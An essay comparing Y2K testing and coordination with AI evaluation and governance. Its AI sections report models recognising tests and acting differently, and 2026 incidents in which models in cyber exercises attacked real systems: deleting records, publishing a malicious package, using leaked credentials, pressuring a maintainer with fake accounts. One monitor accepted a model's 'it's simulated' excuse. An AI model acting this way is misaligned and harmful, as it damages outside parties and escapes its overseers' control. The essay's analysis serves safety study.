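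Anthropic has had more success with goals that have a clear test. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants together. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026 with an automated system that won 23 of 24 comparisons. Success could be measured against the participants' results, although Anthropic judged the outcome itself. Because the goal concerns people misusing AI, meeting it would not show that the AI was aligned.

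A goal due on 1 October 2026 comes closer to alignment. Anthropic planned to check its training data systematically against the published principles it wants Claude to follow, and to carry out regular alignment assessments. On 19 October it reported that it now tests every assessed model against those principles and that interpretability has become an important part of the assessments. A company can meet such a goal by doing the work on time, whatever the assessments find. GAO's phases had the same weakness, since an agency could complete an assessment and discover that most of its systems were broken, but the agency then had a repair to apply.

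Anthropic describes these dates as public goals, not commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that even the company's commitments now amount to a promise to make a good argument, with the company deciding which arguments are good. Anthropic does keep a public record of goals it has completed or substantially changed, so outsiders can see when it moves one. Most companies with a Y2K problem also set their own target date, December 1998, and some missed it, but the real deadline, a year later, was fixed.

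## Testing the repair before the date

The clock test, which a commenter on the LessWrong post *Y2K* considered decisive, showed owners what would fail in 2000 and, after a repair, whether the repair had worked.

Setting the clock forward was an unusually trustworthy test because a program gets the date only from a clock. A payroll program whose clock was set to 1 January 2000 would run in 1997 just as it would on that date, provided its owner also set forward everything it exchanged dates with.

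### What owners saw when they moved the clock

In mid-1997 Chrysler shut down its Sterling Heights assembly plant and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. The chairman, Robert Eaton, said the company "got a lot of surprises." The security system stopped letting anyone in or out. The clocks that recorded working hours also failed, so the company could not have paid its staff.

A year later a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, expecting nothing to happen. The computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. At the Millennium Dome, where London would hold a reception for the new year, staff set the clock to 23.55 on 31 December 1999. When it reached midnight, errors scrolled off the screen faster than anyone could read them.

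Thomas tells all three stories, but they are not equally well sourced. Thomas heard about the Dome test directly from the head of its Y2K project, and the Chrysler account comes from a 1999 bulletin of the International Y2K Cooperation Center. The Swedish story has the weakest source, a web page that collected Y2K reports, but it fits what American plants found. In January 1999 the body that oversees the reliability of North America's electricity supply stated that no nuclear facility had found a Y2K fault that would have stopped its safety systems from shutting down the plant, according to Europhysics News (1999). Shutting down a reactor because of a date error is expensive, but it is the safer way to fail.

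Owners also used simulations to check finished work. In April 1999, Tokyo Electric Power ran one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which had the first Japanese reactor whose control and safety systems were all digital.

Some Y2K tests caused damage. In June 1999, during a test of the emergency generator at the Tillman treatment plant in Los Angeles, a programming fault closed a gate on a sewage pipe. About 4 million gallons overflowed, and the city council demanded a report (Los Angeles Times, *City Council Demands Report on Sewage Spill*, 1999). Grist mentions two other tests that went wrong around that time. In one, computers at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant crashed for seven hours. In the other, someone in Perth, Australia, mistakenly dumped large quantities of chemicals in water.

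### How many embedded systems had the fault

Embedded systems, the small computers built into other equipment, were the hardest part of Y2K to judge because many used dates for unexpected reasons. Redmond Channel Partner's *Get Your Embedded Systems Ready for Y2K* (1999) explained that lifts, for example, kept track of when their next service was due. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed.

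Estimates of how many embedded systems were faulty varied widely. The British figures below come from a government awareness campaign, and the American ones from *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

| What people counted | Date of the estimate | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded systems in general, UK campaign | 1997 | about 5% |
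| Embedded systems in factories, UK campaign | 1997 | about 15% |
| Sophisticated embedded systems, UK campaign | 1997 | 50–80% |
| Kraft's industrial controllers | by 1999 | 0.4% |
| Embedded chips, US projection | late 1998 to early 1999 | 2–3% |
| Embedded chips, US analysis of test results | late 1999 | 0.001% |

Kraft found roughly three faulty controllers out of 832, or about 0.4 percent. It would have found about 42 at the general British rate of 5 percent, and about 125 at the British rate for factories of 15 percent. These differences are too large to be luck.

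The type of equipment probably explains part of this. Dan Miklovic, an analyst at Gartner, said that most industrial controllers had not used real-time clocks until recently. He saw most of the trouble in smart instruments and measuring systems that used a clock to work out when they needed recalibrating.

The unit of counting may matter as much. Kraft counted single controllers, while a "system" can contain many controllers and fails if one of them does. If each controller independently has a 0.4 percent chance of a fault, a system with 13 controllers has a 5 percent chance of having at least one fault (1 − 0.996^13), and a system with 40 has a 15 percent chance. The British and Kraft figures could therefore both be right. The British figure also counts every device that failed a compliance test, which might include some that only displayed the wrong year.

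Kraft's count is more reliable than the British estimate because the company says what it tested, but one food manufacturer's systems can't represent all those in the world. The British campaign put the number of embedded systems at about 7 billion in 1996. Even at Kraft's rate, about 28 million of them would have been faulty.

The American estimate fell by a factor of at least 2,000 within about a year. Testing, which had exposed a danger at Chrysler, showed in this case that the danger was much smaller than people had feared. Andy Nurse, who managed embedded systems for the British campaign, called the problem "a minefield with maybe just one mine in it". Plant owners still had to check their own devices, because they couldn't identify a faulty one from an average.

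### What a clock test could miss

A clock test covers only the dates someone tries. A checklist in Process Engineering's *Leap Year of Faith* (2000) included the change from 1999 to 2000, the leap day, 9 September 1999 (9/9/99) and the next leap year, 2004. A windowed program would have passed on all of these dates but might still fail in 2020.

A failed test also did not always lead to a repair. In a survey by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, people could not find the source of the problem in 53 percent of the systems they had identified as non-compliant.

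Links between systems caused more trouble. *Leap Year of Faith* describes a faulty system that runs well with the wrong date but passes that date to a second system, which shuts down. Testing the first system alone would not have revealed the problem. A backup with the same design gave no protection, because the same date would stop both. Because systems were linked, GAO told federal agencies to test in stages, starting with single pieces of software and ending with whole chains of connected systems. A company could test its own equipment this way, but it needed its suppliers and banks to cooperate to test the rest of the chain.

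The worst errors were perhaps those that left a system running. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the Senate committee argued that a crash is better for a system's owner than a fault that lets it keep running. Technicians can see a crash and repair it. If a faulty system keeps running, users go on trusting it and its errors spread to other systems. A laboratory system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome screening results before a health visitor noticed the pattern.

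Repairs could also introduce new faults. At the rollover, a faulty fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. A second clock test, run after the repair, could reveal such faults if the owner left time for one.

### Checking climate models against past warming

Climate scientists check their models against warming that has already happened, because they cannot skip ahead to a later date or test a warmer climate on another planet. The fairest check uses old projections, since the modellers could not have adjusted them to fit temperatures that nobody had yet measured.

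In a 2020 paper, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming later observed. Ten of them matched. A projection can miss because the model has the physics wrong or because people emitted more or less than the modellers assumed. To separate the two, the paper also compared how much warming each model produced for a given change in the planet's energy balance. On that measure, 14 of the 17 matched.

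This is good evidence for the relationship behind the carbon budget, and the budget for 1.5 °C extrapolates only a little beyond it, because only 0.13 °C of warming remained in 2025. Climate scientists have to go much further beyond the evidence to predict what ice sheets will do at 2.5 °C, or how the climate will respond when people remove CO2 on a scale they have never attempted. They can at least say how far a prediction goes beyond the conditions in which they have tested their models.

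### What a test of an AI model can show

AI companies test a model before release in two main ways. Capability evaluations measure what it can do, such as finding security flaws in software. Alignment evaluations put it in situations where it could misbehave and record what it does.

Neither transfers easily to a more capable system. Suppose evaluators find that a model never breaks out of its test environment. It may be unwilling or unable to. If it is unable, the result is no evidence of what a later model that can break out would do, just as Chrysler could not have learned how its systems would handle 2000 by setting a clock to 1998.

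Evaluators can't give today's model the abilities of a future one, but they can partly compensate by making misbehaviour easier, for instance by putting passwords where the model will find them. This is the closest AI equivalent to setting a computer's clock forward to test a Year 2000 repair. It shows what today's model does with an opportunity that a stronger model could create for itself, but not whether the stronger model would do the same. The opportunity may also look suspiciously convenient to the model being tested.

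Clean results, however many, also cannot rule out rare failures. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs, evaluators can be 95 percent confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000, because a model with that failure rate would still have a 5 percent chance of a perfect record (0.997^1,000). A model that carries out a million similar tasks a day could then fail about 3,000 times a day and still be consistent with the test results. This calculation holds only if the test runs resemble real use. According to Anthropic, how to build alignment evaluations that give a representative picture of a system's behavior in real use is an open research problem.

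### How often models recognise a test

A payroll program can't tell a false date from a true one. Language models can often tell a test from real use.

In the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from public tests and others from real conversations and tasks. They asked models to estimate how likely each one was to come from a test. Given one random test transcript and one random real one, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time. People did so 92 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. Both Gemini and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats, which is unfortunate because the most dangerous behaviour involves agents.

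Needham and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model might be able to answer such a question without ever raising it unprompted. Some models do raise it. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned being tested in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit. That figure counts only the suspicions the model wrote down, and the work on translating internal activity into text found with Claude Opus 4.6 that a model can believe it is in a test without mentioning it.

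Recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In another 2025 paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, for example by withholding or distorting information relevant to its task. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often included references to a possible alignment test, and the team found that this awareness made covert behaviour rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks it isn't being tested.

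These figures describe models from 2025, and newer ones are more capable. The figures also vary with the design of the test, so they don't give a single rate that applies to all models. They still show that a good result can't be trusted the way a successful clock test can.

### Models that attacked real systems during tests

In 2026 several models that were in contact with the real world concluded that they were in a test and behaved worse. These studies might lead one to expect the reverse.

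OpenAI disclosed that during testing, some of its models had reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. It reported its first three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

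All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Evaluators told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. Seven runs were involved, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours. Three of the four models had quite different reasons for what they did:

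- Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it had found a real company. It assumed that it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped as soon as it realised its mistake.
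- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic gave a fairly reassuring first explanation, that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In September it withdrew part of this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Its longer assessment found "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

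The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and changed what it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed the same computer output to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could read the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish.

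Anthropic is less sure what the model "really" believed. Its study of the model's internal activity found only weak signs that the model was sometimes overconfident or insincere when it said it believed it was in a simulation. It found no indication that any model hid evidence, coordinated with others or pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, except that it had deliberately given the models internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21 percent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

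AISI's researchers then repeated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because otherwise no test could count against a model that had learned to say it thought it was being tested.

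Like the Los Angeles sewage spill, these incidents were rehearsals that did harm or could have. Engineers can prevent such harm by disconnecting the tests from the internet. The remaining problem is that Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never given a model a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

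### Whether weaker models give enough warning

Carlsmith hopes that people can learn from the failures of weaker AI. For this to work, each model only has to be a partial test of the next.

The incidents of 2026 partly support this. Anthropic had seen milder versions of both problems before. Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical and then made excuses for doing it in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials. The incidents were also survivable, and developers could study them. Anthropic says that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch this behaviour.

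However, the warning covered only the kind of failure, not its severity. The models also don't form a trend that anyone could have extended. When researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed. Someone who had studied only that model might have expected similar clues to restrain Mythos 5. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time.

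That fall is hard to interpret because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on a real network, or they might wrongly conclude that it was also simulated, as Mythos 5 did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the rate fell because of improved training or because the newer models recognised the evaluation.

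Amway's managers knew why their mixing system had rejected a batch of chemicals, so they knew what else would fail. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and could not identify a single cause. Adding more alignment training reduced the problem on a separate test, but without a known cause, it is unclear whether this will work on a stronger model.

Learning from these failures also depended on transcripts that showed the models' actions and reasoning. Even with that record, one type of monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. If a future model deliberately hid its actions, developers would lose much of this evidence.

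Partial tests are therefore most useful for the next AI model, if it is only slightly more capable than the last. They are similarly useful for a climate model that has to predict only another 0.13 °C of warming. But without a scale for measuring capability, AI developers can't tell how much more capable the next model will be, and the system that matters most may be several models away.

Repeating the test is also harder with AI models. Chrysler could correct its security system, turn the clocks to 31 December 1999 again and trust the result. Anthropic's pre-release checks now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, and the company has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that other researchers can study it. Later models' training data may include that transcript, and those models could then recognise the exercise.

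## Getting everyone to act in time

Even when a test shows owners what will fail, they will repair it only if they have a reason to pay for the repair. Most organisations with a Y2K problem had that reason, because they would have borne much of the loss themselves. But a country that emits CO2 bears only a small part of the harm it causes. An AI developer that slows down may lose its lead while its rivals keep everyone exposed to the same danger.

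### Who paid when a system failed

If Chrysler had ignored the results of its clock test, its own plant would have stopped. It kept most of the benefit of its repairs whether or not other carmakers made theirs, so it could start without anyone's agreement. In its final report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) says that each organisation was mainly responsible for its own repairs, and estimates that private organisations spent $200 billion worldwide. Developed countries gave poorer ones a little over $100 million for Y2K projects, while the World Bank lent another $169 million.

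Some of the losses fell on businesses that had not caused the fault. When Racal's card terminals failed in December 1999, British shops said they had lost $5 million in sales, although the manufacturer had made the mistake and a bank had supplied the machines. A company could also repair everything it owned and still have to stop work because a supplier had not repaired its own systems.

This dependence helped because it gave large companies a reason to press their suppliers. Thomas thinks failures did not spread between companies partly because the main supply chains contained the largest firms, which took care to repair both their own systems and the links between systems. The Center makes the same point about countries, which gained little from their own repairs if a neighbour they relied on could not function.

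Self-interest was not enough at first, because the people who understood the danger did not control the budgets. A British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995 found that 70 percent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15 percent of senior managers. Only 8 percent of the organisations had carried out a full audit. In early 1999, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that company boards were still treating Y2K as purely technical.

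### Auditors, fines and coordinators

Auditors could get directors' attention. They normally approve a company's accounts on the assumption that it will stay in business, which was doubtful for a company whose systems might stop in January 2000. By 1997 most audit firms had written to tell clients that the auditors would need assurance that every critical system would keep working. Directors who had ignored the IT department could not easily ignore the auditors, because trouble with the accounts would come well before 2000.

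Thomas concludes from this that changes to audit standards and regulation make boards act. Thomas ran Y2K services for Deloitte, which profited from the work, but also describes how suppliers abused the demand for certificates. Some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, to make customers replace it.

Visa had to deal with a free-rider problem. When a shop's terminal rejects a valid card, the customer may blame Visa, which hurts all of its roughly 20,000 member banks. The bank responsible for the terminal bears only part of that damage, so it has too little reason to fix the fault quickly. Visa therefore prepared to fine such banks every month until they did. Thomas says the fines could reach £10,000 a month, but a press report that Thomas quotes gives a range from £600 to £100,000, depending on the volume of business. Visa could make this threat because it could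 trace the faulty terminals and the banks needed its network.

The US government first tried to make companies reveal how prepared they were for Y2K. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reminded public companies that its anti-fraud rules covered what they told investors about the problem. In March 1998, many still disclosed little, and some left Y2K out entirely because they did not consider it a material threat. According to the Senate committee, the SEC also took action against brokers that failed to report on their readiness.

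Companies had a good reason to say little, since an honest account of a fault could help someone sue them. Congress passed two laws to deal with this:

- The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 made it much harder to use a company's statements about its readiness against it in court. It also protected companies that shared information in good faith and turned out to be wrong.
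- The Y2K Act of July 1999 made most customers give notice before they sued. The supplier then had 30 days to respond and, if it offered a repair, another 60 days to carry it out. The act also limited some of the damages that a court could award.

The Y2K Act of 1999 reduced what a supplier stood to lose from a fault, which by itself weakened the incentive to prevent one. It made sense mainly because only five months were left, and a supplier's engineers were more useful repairing software than preparing evidence for a trial.

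Coordination also came late. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan asked for a study of Y2K in 1996 and urged President Clinton to put someone in charge, but Clinton did not create the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion until February 1998. Its chair, John Koskinen, brought government and industry together and monitored their progress. According to Slate, the Democratic White House and the Republican Congress agreed that this was necessary. In the House of Representatives, Stephen Horn published quarterly report cards on federal agencies, so the public could see which ones had fallen behind.

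The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened only in February 1999, after officials from more than 120 countries had met at the United Nations. The World Bank paid for it, but it was never formally part of the Bank or the UN. According to the center's report, this was an advantage because official status might have slowed it down. The center sent a bulletin about every ten days to more than 400 people in over 170 countries and organised 45 regional conferences.

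The Center could not order anyone to repair anything. Its report says that it made the work of those solving Y2K more efficient, rather than solving the problem itself. This was enough because countries already wanted to repair their systems and lost nothing by telling others how. A similar body could help AI developers share safety methods, but it would have much less effect on a developer that gains by not slowing down.

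### Why holding back is harder for emitters and AI developers

Suppose a country can avoid emitting a tonne of CO2 for $50, and that this prevents $100 of damage worldwide, $5 of it in that country. The world gains $50 but the country loses $45. Each country would like the others to cut emissions but has little reason to cut its own. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

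Aidan Davison and John Phillimore, two Australian researchers whose work Slate describes, give other reasons why Y2K was easier than climate change. The computer industry constantly patches and replaces its products, so Y2K only sped up something it already did. People also saw the bug as a design error, and nobody proposed to solve it by giving up computers. Climate change raises much more divisive questions about where people live, what they eat and how they travel. AI developers are at least as used to rapid change as the programmers of the 1990s, but slowing down means delaying the product they exist to build.

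They may also lose their lead by doing so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from MIRI's governance team, that developers who worry about catastrophe are stuck in a collective action problem. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, someone else would catch up, probably within a couple of years. The paper also cites Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him.

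One careful developer might achieve little on its own. Suppose five companies are racing and each has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 9.6 percent (1 − 0.98^5). If one company stops, the risk falls to 7.8 percent. Everyone shares that benefit, but the company that stopped bears the whole loss. The risk may fall by even less if its customers and researchers move to the other companies.

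The main objection is that unsafe products hurt the companies that make them. Customers do not want an AI agent that deletes their records or lies about its work, and an agent that breaks into another company's systems can bring lawsuits and new regulation. A developer that fixes such faults gets a better product, much as Chrysler got a working payroll. Extinction would also kill the developers, so they can't shift all of that harm onto others.

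This is a good reason to expect companies to correct faults that their customers notice. It is much weaker for a fault that stays hidden until AI is more capable, because a company can sell today's model profitably without finding it. A company also can't lose more than it owns, however much damage it does to other people.

The threat of extinction is different, because a developer that believes in it has a strong selfish reason to be careful. In the example above, stopping reduces a company's own chance of dying by 1.8 percentage points, which most people would value at a great deal of money. But a company that puts the risk per developer at 0.01 percent rather than 2 percent sees almost nothing to gain from stopping, and one that shares Musk's reasoning may think that stopping makes no difference. Free-riding is therefore only part of the AI problem, because the companies also disagree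 about how large the danger is and whether they can reduce it.

### Games with an uncertain threshold

A shared danger can sometimes stop people from free-riding. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested when this happens. They had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. Each player started with €11 to spend, plus €20 set aside to cover losses, and could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents and ten more at €1. The cheap chips stood for ordinary emission cuts and the expensive ones for removing CO2 from the air. Every chip paid 5 cents to each player in the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, each player lost about €15.

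Without the threshold, this game would be a prisoners' dilemma. A cheap chip earns the group 50 cents, but its buyer pays 10 cents and gets back only 5, so a selfish player buys none.

A known threshold of 150 chips changes this. If the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. Buying them is then in that player's own interest, so the group only has to agree on who buys what. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes such a case as one where "nature herself enforces an agreement".

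In another version, the players knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had chosen. To be safe, the group would have had to buy all 200. But each chip after the 100th reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. Adding the usual 5 cents, an expensive chip costs €1 and returns 20 cents. Each player does better by leaving the expensive chips to the others, and once enough players do so, even the cheap chips stop being worth buying.

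When the players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe. In both failures, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised. Knowing the exact size of the loss, rather than only that it would be between €10 and €20, made no difference. When the players did not know the threshold, all 20 groups failed. Sixteen had bought too few chips to have any chance of success, and the other four had at most a 20 percent chance.

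Before buying chips, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own. When only the threshold was uncertain, the average proposal was 166 chips and the pledges added up to about 158, but the groups bought only 77. Countries' climate policies look uncomfortably similar, since their latest pledges fall far short of UNEP's pathway.

The next experiment looked at how much uncertainty it takes to destroy cooperation. By the reasoning above, the last expensive chip is worth buying if it reduces the expected loss by at least 95 cents, its price minus the 5 cents it returns. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of R chips, each chip reduces the expected loss by €15 ÷ R. Cooperation should therefore hold up to a range of 15 ÷ 0.95 = 15.8 chips and fail beyond it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about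 Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students, again in groups of ten:

| Threshold | Groups that made sure of avoiding catastrophe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss, while every group in the 140–160 version failed. So cooperation broke down roughly where the theory predicted. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and shouldn't be counted as a second confirmation.

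Players in these games chose only once, so they couldn't respond to whether others kept their word. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) used a game with ten rounds. They put 240 people at an Australian university into groups of six and gave each player $40. Each round, players could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common account. If the group missed the threshold, they would lose 90 percent of what they had left.

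When players knew that the threshold was $120, nine of ten groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, three of ten groups raised at least $120. Contributions did not collapse completely in the second case, since the groups still raised $101 on average. These groups may have done better than the German students because they could watch one another, but the games also differed in other ways.

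In a third version, players learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. Seven of ten groups then raised at least $120, up from three, but with so few groups the increase could be due to chance. Only two of the seven raised the $132 needed to be certain of reaching the threshold.

### A game with an uncertain end date

*Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which players knew how much their group had to raise but not always the deadline. The 246 players, mostly students in Brussels, were split into 41 groups of six. Each player started with 40 units of play money, exchangeable for euros, and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round. A group that failed to raise 120 units had a 90 percent chance of losing everything its players had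 kept.

Some groups knew that they had exactly ten rounds. For others, the game had a one-in-three chance of ending after round 8 and after each later round, or a one-in-five chance starting after round 6. All three versions lasted ten rounds on average, but in both uncertain versions a group that planned for ten rounds had a more than even chance of running out of time.

The preprint by Fernández Domingos and colleagues gives the counts:

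| End of the game | Groups that reached the target | When successful groups reached it, on average | Players in successful groups who gave exactly half their money |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 10 | 8 of 12 | round 10 | 44% |
| Any time from round 8 | 9 of 14 | round 8 | 31% |
| Any time from round 6 | 7 of 15 | round 8 | 19% |

Success was rarest when the end was most uncertain, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The evidence is clearer that people who didn't know the end date contributed earlier. This fits a computer simulation in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012), in which players who knew the number of rounds put off contributing for as long as they could. A fixed date may therefore encourage delay as well as effort, which could be one reason so few people worked on Y2K in 1989.

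When the end was uncertain, successful groups also shared the burden less equally. A fair share was half of each player's money, since six contributions of 20 units make 120. Fewer players gave exactly that, and more gave either less or more. Successful groups also depended more on reciprocity, with players contributing more after a round in which the others had been generous. If AI developers behaved the same way, an early move by one could encourage the rest, and a visible refusal could discourage them.

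AI has both kinds of uncertainty. Nobody knows when someone will build a dangerous system, which might lead people to act sooner. But it is also unclear how capable a system can become before it is dangerous, and this resembles the uncertainty that made the groups in Magdeburg fail. Even if a forecaster could name the exact date of a future model, developers would still disagree about whether it was over the threshold.

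### From student groups to states and companies

The experiments are good evidence about causes, because the groups' games differed mainly in what the players knew. The 2014 experiment is especially useful because its theory had predicted, before anyone played, where cooperation would fail. The experiments are much weaker evidence about how often real negotiations will fail. The players were mostly students who risked the price of a few meals, had equal resources and represented only themselves. They also couldn't punish one another, whereas states can impose sanctions and companies can refuse to do business.

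In the theory, the dividing line depends on how much each player stands to lose. A loss of €15 puts it at 15.8 chips. A loss of €150 would move it to 158 chips, and even uncertainty about where the threshold lies between 100 and 200 should no longer prevent cooperation. The theory therefore implies that people who expect a large enough loss can cooperate despite a great deal of uncertainty, so uncertainty wouldn't necessarily prevent an agreement on AI. No ethical experiment could test this with stakes like extinction.

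That result is hopeful, but it depends on the players believing that they could suffer the loss. The students in Magdeburg knew about the threshold and the consequences of missing it because the experimenters told them. AI developers and governments have no comparable authority to tell them, and many doubt that the danger is real.

The games are also too easy in one respect, because a group succeeded if its total contributions were large enough, so a generous player could make up for a selfish one. Emissions work in roughly the same way, but nine AI companies that stop can't make up for a tenth that continues. An agreement on AI needs almost everyone who could build such a system, although far fewer people could do that than emit CO2.

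### Changing the incentives for AI

If fear of the threshold is not enough, countries can agree on a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members limited their trade with countries that stayed outside. Once enough countries had joined, an outsider lost more from the trade restrictions than it gained from free-riding. Visa's fines gave a bank with faulty terminals a similar reason to fix them.

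The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is an attempt to do this for AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The limit for the ban is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much. Because better methods would gradually make a limit on compute ineffective, the agreement would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general.

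Most of the agreement is about detecting violations. Members would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, and governments would also rely on intelligence services, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Penalties would start with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If these failed, members could use other means to disrupt a dangerous project.

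Checking matters so much because it determines how harsh the penalties must be. Suppose a secret project is worth 100 to a country if it succeeds and nothing if inspectors find it. If inspectors find half of such projects, a penalty above 100 makes cheating a loss on average. If they find nine in ten, the penalty only has to exceed about 11, but if they find one in ten, it has to exceed 900. No penalty would deter a government that expected superintelligence to put it beyond the reach of sanctions, so inspectors would have to find its project in time to stop it.

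Y2K organisers needed far less oversight because hardly anyone gained by secretly leaving a date field unrepaired. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would have serious drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, the end of the American lead and new powers that governments could abuse. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as greater transparency. They think governments that understood the danger would agree, because even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be unacceptable. The theory behind the Magdeburg games partly supports this, but a government that believed the 10 percent estimate would still want to know that its rivals had stopped.

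OpenAI's proposal for common limits based on perplexity has no penalty so far, so it is more like the pledges in those games.

Members of the US Congress have proposed something closer to the levers used in Y2K. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones, and none has become law. They differ in how they would change a developer's incentives:

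- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This resembles an auditor's power to withhold approval of accounts, except that the danger may begin while a company is still using the model internally.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. It would also put government evaluators inside the companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
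- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on how the regulator used its power to block models.

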